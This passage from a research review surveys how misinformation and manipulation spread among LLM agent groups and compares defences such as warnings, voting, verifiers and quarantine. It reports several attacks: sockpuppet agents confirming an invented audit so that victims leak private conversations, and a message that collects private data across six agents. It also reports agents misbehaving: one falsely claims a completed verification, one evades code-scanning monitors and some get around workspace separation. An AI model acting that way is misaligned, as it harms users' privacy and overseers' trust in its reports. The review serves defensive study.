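They also put the words "Official source" in front of each of the original web pages in the search results. Acceptance was 83.4%, almost the same as without labels. The labels had little chance of working because none of the official pages mentioned the invented things, so even an agent that trusted those pages completely would have learned nothing about the claim. The source agent's articles could also push the labelled pages out of the top three results. An official page with a company's full product list would be a better test.

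By contrast, Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a brief warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune to them.

The difference most likely arose because their warning described something an agent can recognise in the text. An agent needs no knowledge of whales to notice that a message urges its reader to take up a cause, save it in memory and recruit others. But the sentence "Xiaomi released a wristband in 2022" looks the same whether it is true or false. An agent that follows the reminder to assess it will search the web and find articles that support it, which leaves the agent no means of carrying out the check.

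Other differences between the experiments may have contributed. Papadopoulos and colleagues used a stricter test of acceptance and different models, and only Qwen3-8B received the reminder. A fairer comparison would give the agents on the simulated web a specific warning too, for example that some participants are paid to promote products that don't exist. Such a warning might work much better than the general reminder, but it might also make agents reject real products.

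A specific warning also requires the operator to foresee the threat. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect such protections to face a harder test in larger networks of agents, because more effective messages will have more opportunity to evolve there.

A general warning can work well if agents have something to compare the text with. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, groups of three agents debated questions about common sense, everyday morality and facts, and some or all of the agents had read a misleading passage. The researchers added one sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the passage, the warning raised the group's accuracy by up to 18 percentage points if the agents voted on the answer, and by up to 28 if the last speaker's answer was final. With voting, the gain was clear in eight of nine combinations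 of model and question type.

This sentence is much like the reminder that had little effect on Qwen3-8B. But the models in the debates had already learned a good deal about common sense and morality, which gave them grounds to reject the passage, whereas no model could have learned anything about a product invented for the experiment. The only combination without a clear gain was Llama-3.3 on factual questions that take several steps to answer. That fits this explanation, though the other two models did gain on those questions.

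The sentence required no extra model calls. When the passage was true or there was no passage, changes in accuracy ranged from −6 to +3 points, and none was statistically significant. But the experiment had only about 100 to 180 questions per combination, so it could have missed a loss of a few points.

Xu and colleagues tested two longer instructions on MANBENCH, their benchmark in which a group argues for a wrong answer. With "cognitive anchoring", the agent first works out its own answer, then compares the group's claims with it, and must justify any change of mind. With "source scrutiny", the agent examines the conversation for roles and persuasive techniques, and treats an unusually smooth consensus as a sign of manipulation. The table shows how many correct answers GPT-4o gave up.

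| Group and time of answer | No defence (%) | Cognitive anchoring (%) | Source scrutiny (%) |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Generic group, at once | 46.0 | 17.8 | 26.5 |
| Role-based group, at once | 56.0 | 17.0 | 25.2 |
| Role-based group, from summary | 33.6 | 15.2 | 14.5 |

Both instructions removed at least two-fifths of the errors, and anchoring removed more than source scrutiny when the agent answered immediately. But anchoring helps only when the agent has relevant knowledge of its own. An agent that asked itself whether o3 had a list of 93 contacts would have known nothing that could confirm or refute it. Source scrutiny can make an agent distrust a group that is right, since agents that have all checked the same fact also agree readily. These tests could not reveal that weakness because the groups were always wrong.

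### Checks that don't start from the group's answer

An agent that has seen the group's conclusion may look only for evidence that supports it. To avoid this, an operator can give a checking agent the question without the answer, such as "How many people does the hall seat?" instead of "Confirm that the hall seats 400". The checking agent should also start with a clean context and choose its own sources.

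A neutral question may not be enough without a clean context. Yu and colleagues let agents search again using the neutral question from the recommendation test, and this helped only a little. These agents still had their notes and old search results, so this result doesn't show what a fresh agent would have found.

The checker's choice of sources matters because an attacker can control the obvious ones. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, posted in a forum, exchanged messages and traded. An attacker registered three agents with official-sounding names. Each told a victim about the same invented audit and said the other two could confirm it, so an agent that tried to verify the story ended up asking the attacker. Many agents complied, and one sent details of five private conversations.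 Another reported completing a verification, but the system's logs had no record of it. Some agents refused to accept agreement as proof.

A group can also keep its members' judgments independent by having them answer separately and then vote. Suppose an uninformed agent gets a yes-or-no question right 80% of the time, and one that has read a false passage gets it right 20% of the time. If three agents answer independently, their majority is right in

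- 90% of cases if none has read the passage,
- 70% if one has,
- 30% if two have,
- 10% if all three have.

The vote thus gives good protection against a single misinformed agent and almost none against a shared error.

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* compared such votes with debates in which the same number of agents had read the passage. With one misinformed agent out of three, debate was never significantly better than separate votes. On moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models, because the misinformed agent persuaded agents that would otherwise have outvoted it. With two or three misinformed agents, debate was up to 24 points better under voting. When all three had read the passage, though, debate still ended 16 to 45 points below a single agent that hadn't. Debates used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, compared with 900 to 4,800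 for separate answers.

Misinformed agents had more chances to win others over because they disagreed with them more often. When an uninformed agent disagreed with a misinformed one, it was no more likely to adopt that agent's answer than a dissenting answer from an uninformed peer. Agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer more often when it spoke last (24 to 62% of cases) than when it spoke first (at most 17%).

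These experiments compared voting with "consensus", which meant taking the last speaker's answer. With one misinformed agent, voting was 6 to 13 points more accurate in four of the nine combinations of model and question type. With three misinformed agents, consensus was about as accurate as voting or up to 9 points better, perhaps because the last speaker could weigh the arguments it had read. In groups of five, consensus was nearly always at least as accurate, though for one of the three models this was largely because votes that the scoring program couldn't read counted as lost. An operator seldom knows how many agents have read something false, so the results don't support one rule for every group, but they suggest recording each agent's answer before any discussion and varying which agent speaks last.

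The researchers also added a verifier that listed unsupported claims just before the vote. It changed 2 to 25% of the final answers but never raised accuracy, and on moral questions it lowered accuracy by 7 or 8 points for two models. They attribute this to timing, because the agents had already stated their solutions. The verifier also seems to have worked only from the debate, so it could identify unsupported claims but not check whether they were true.

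### A defence that combines checking, weighting and removal

Jamshidi combined an outside check with two other measures, in groups of six agents that exchanged answers over five rounds. A separate verifier judged each factual claim. The system then gave every agent a weight based on the share $H$ of its claims that the verifier had rejected:

$$w = \frac{1}{1+\lambda H}$$

A higher $\lambda$ makes the weight fall faster as an agent's share of false claims rises. If $\lambda$ were 5, an agent with 10% false claims would have a weight of 0.67, and one with 40% would have 0.33. The system also removed any agent whose share of false claims exceeded a threshold. The table shows how well each part worked against attacks.

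| Defence | False claims (%) | Correct answers (%) |
| :- | :- | :- |
| None | 11.8 | 81.2 |
| Removing unreliable agents | 10.4 | 82.9 |
| Weighting agents by reliability | 9.7 | 83.6 |
| Outside verification | 8.9 | 84.4 |
| Weighting and verification | 8.3 | 85.3 |
| All three | 7.2 | 86.7 |

Verification alone achieved more than half of the full defence's reduction in false claims. The full defence used about 10% more tokens than an undefended group. One table in the paper gives 8.1% false claims for the full defence instead of 7.2%, so small differences between the rows may not mean much.

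The weights and removals depend on the verifier's decisions, so the defence can't be more reliable than the verifier. On 1,000 sampled claims, the verifier agreed with human judges 93% of the time. When Jamshidi corrupted 30% of the verifier's decisions at random, the group made as many false claims as it had with no defence, and at 40% it made more. Random errors do less harm than systematic ones, such as trusting a website that is wrong about a whole subject.

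Shortening the discussion worked almost as well. After one round without any defence, 8.2% of claims were false and 86.4% of answers were correct, close to the full defence's results after five rounds. After ten undefended rounds, 16.1% of claims were false. Stopping early also has a drawback, because discussion corrected slightly more errors than it spread when nobody was attacking.

Mixing models brought no clear benefit either. Without a defence, 11.8% of the mixed group's claims were false, compared with 8.8%, 10.4% and 14.8% for groups that each used only one of its three models. A checker's accuracy may therefore matter more than whether it runs a different model from the agents it checks, but this experiment didn't test that directly because it varied the group's members and not the checker.

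### Testing the world directly

A direct test can avoid most of these problems, because its result doesn't depend on what any agent thinks. Fetching a web page showed Gemini 2.5 Pro that nobody was blocking its network, and failed predictions ended the theories about restarts among OpenAI's agents. The test works best if the agent writes down beforehand which result would prove it wrong. Otherwise the agent can explain away any outcome, as Gemini did with its search results.

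Some claims can't be tested safely or practically. An agent can quickly open a file to check what it contains, but it can't safely set fire to a building to check whether it's fireproof. The agents that believed there was a strict scorer couldn't see any scores to check that belief against.

### Separate workspaces and quarantine

Separating agents can limit how far a false belief spreads once one of them holds it. Limiting who could message whom usually stopped the causes that Papadopoulos and colleagues studied, but it did little on the simulated web, where every agent searched the same pages. Groups with separate workspaces therefore also need separate records and, preferably, separate searches. An operator can then have two groups do the same important task and compare the results. Disagreement shows that at least one group is wrong, but the groups may agree only because they share a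 source.

Separation also blocks useful information. If one group finds that a bridge is closed, other groups can't learn of it from that group's log. Agents may also get around the separation, as OpenAI's agents did when they set up their own message board.

A group can remove the agents that seem unreliable instead of separating everyone, but strict removal can also reduce correct answers. When Jamshidi lowered the threshold for removal from 20% false claims to 10%, the average number of agents removed rose from 1.2 to 1.9. False claims fell from 7.2% to 6.1%, but correct answers also fell, from 86.7% to 84.1%.

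Removing an agent was also unusually effective in that system because the program rebuilt each agent's context in every round from its neighbours' latest answers. A removed agent's text therefore disappeared at once unless another agent had repeated it. In a group that keeps lasting notes and documents, the removed agent's claims would remain in them.

Such a group would need to quarantine entries as well as agents. An agent or program that doubts an entry would move it out of ordinary search results, mark everything that depends on it and ask for a check. If the entry passed the check, it would go back. Unlike deletion, quarantine does little lasting harm if the doubt is mistaken.

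But a detector could easily flag more true entries than false ones. Suppose 40 of 1,000 entries are false, and the detector flags 90% of the false entries and 10% of the true ones. It quarantines 36 false entries and 96 true ones, so almost three-quarters of the quarantined entries are true. Until someone checks them, the group works without 96 correct facts.

A small fraction of the agents on Microsoft Research's platform adopted security-related habits of their own without such a system, and these habits limited how far attacks spread. A few cautious agents can help others because a message that needs forwarding stops at an agent that refuses to pass it on. They would help less against a false claim in a shared document, which every agent can read directly. The platform also had a reputation score, a 30-minute delay between posts and limits on tool use, but these did not prevent one malicious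 message from passing through all six agents in a test group and collecting private data from each. It circulated for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their limits.

### When the lone agent is right

The main objection to these measures is that suspicion can protect a group from a lying scout but also make it ignore the only member that knows the truth, such as the agent that knew about the dam in the hidden-profile tests.

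Xu and colleagues found that training can make a model too resistant to its peers. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on examples of resisting a misleading group. Before the training, the model gave up 99.5% of its correct answers to a role-based group, and afterwards it gave up 18.2%. But when the other agents all gave the right answer, the trained model still switched away from its own right answer in 38.5% of cases. It had apparently learned to contradict its peers rather than ignore them, since ignoring them would have left its answer unchanged.

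Adding examples in which the group was right largely solved the problem. The model trained on both kinds of examples gave up 21.5% of its correct answers when the group was misleading and only 1.1% when the group was correct. Including both kinds therefore reduced its resistance to a misleading group by about three percentage points. This test put a suspicious agent with a correct group, which is not quite the same as a lone agent facing a suspicious group.

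*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* comes closer to that case. On the common-sense questions, giving a true passage to one agent out of three produced 48 to 81% of the improvement from giving it to all three. A false passage given to one agent did only 25 to 28% of the damage it did when all three had it. A lone agent therefore had more influence in debate when it was right than when it was wrong, probably because the others could recognise a good argument. A vote without discussion would have lost this advantage. On the factual questions the difference was smaller, and one model didn't show it.

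A game in the AI Village shows how suspicion can go wrong when agents don't demand good evidence for it. In *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, Tekofsky describes 12 agents building a computer game together. Each agent rolled a die every morning, and any that rolled a 1 had to smuggle references to eggs into the game that day. The others could call up to four meetings a day and vote out a suspect. With six-sided dice, an average day would have two saboteurs and only about one day in nine would have none, so the agents had good reason to be alert.

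On the first day, technical problems kept GPT-5 quiet, and the other agents grew wary of it. On the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 studied the blank spaces in a script GPT-5 had written and claimed to see the word "EGG" in them. All the other agents voted with DeepSeek, and GPT-5 apologised, although it was never a saboteur. The group's search for hidden eggs had produced a shared false belief, and the group lost a worker for the day.

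Tekofsky also notes that more capable agents tended to mistake clumsiness for sabotage. But two of the real saboteurs added an egg without anyone noticing. The agents had written programs that scanned new code for suspicious words, and Claude Opus 4.6 evaded them by drawing the egg as a shape.

An attacker can also create distrust on purpose. On Microsoft Research's platform, an attacker got a respected agent to post that another agent was behaving suspiciously. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented further evidence. One agent correctly called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" but received more downvotes than upvotes, which made it less visible under a voting system meant to reward reliable agents.

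In both cases, the agents suspected another agent without questioning the accusation against it. They could have treated "GPT-5 hid an egg in this script" like any other log entry, by asking for evidence and having an agent that hadn't heard the accusation check the script. That agent would probably not have found the word without being told what to look for. The same procedure protects a lone agent that is right, such as the one that knows about the dam, because the others would respond to its report by having someone look upstream instead of voting.

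Neither Yu and colleagues nor Jamshidi compared groups with and without such a log. They also did not test limiting what a source agent may write or quarantining single entries. A useful test would be to plant true claims that only one agent knows alongside the false ones, and count how many of each the group ends up using.
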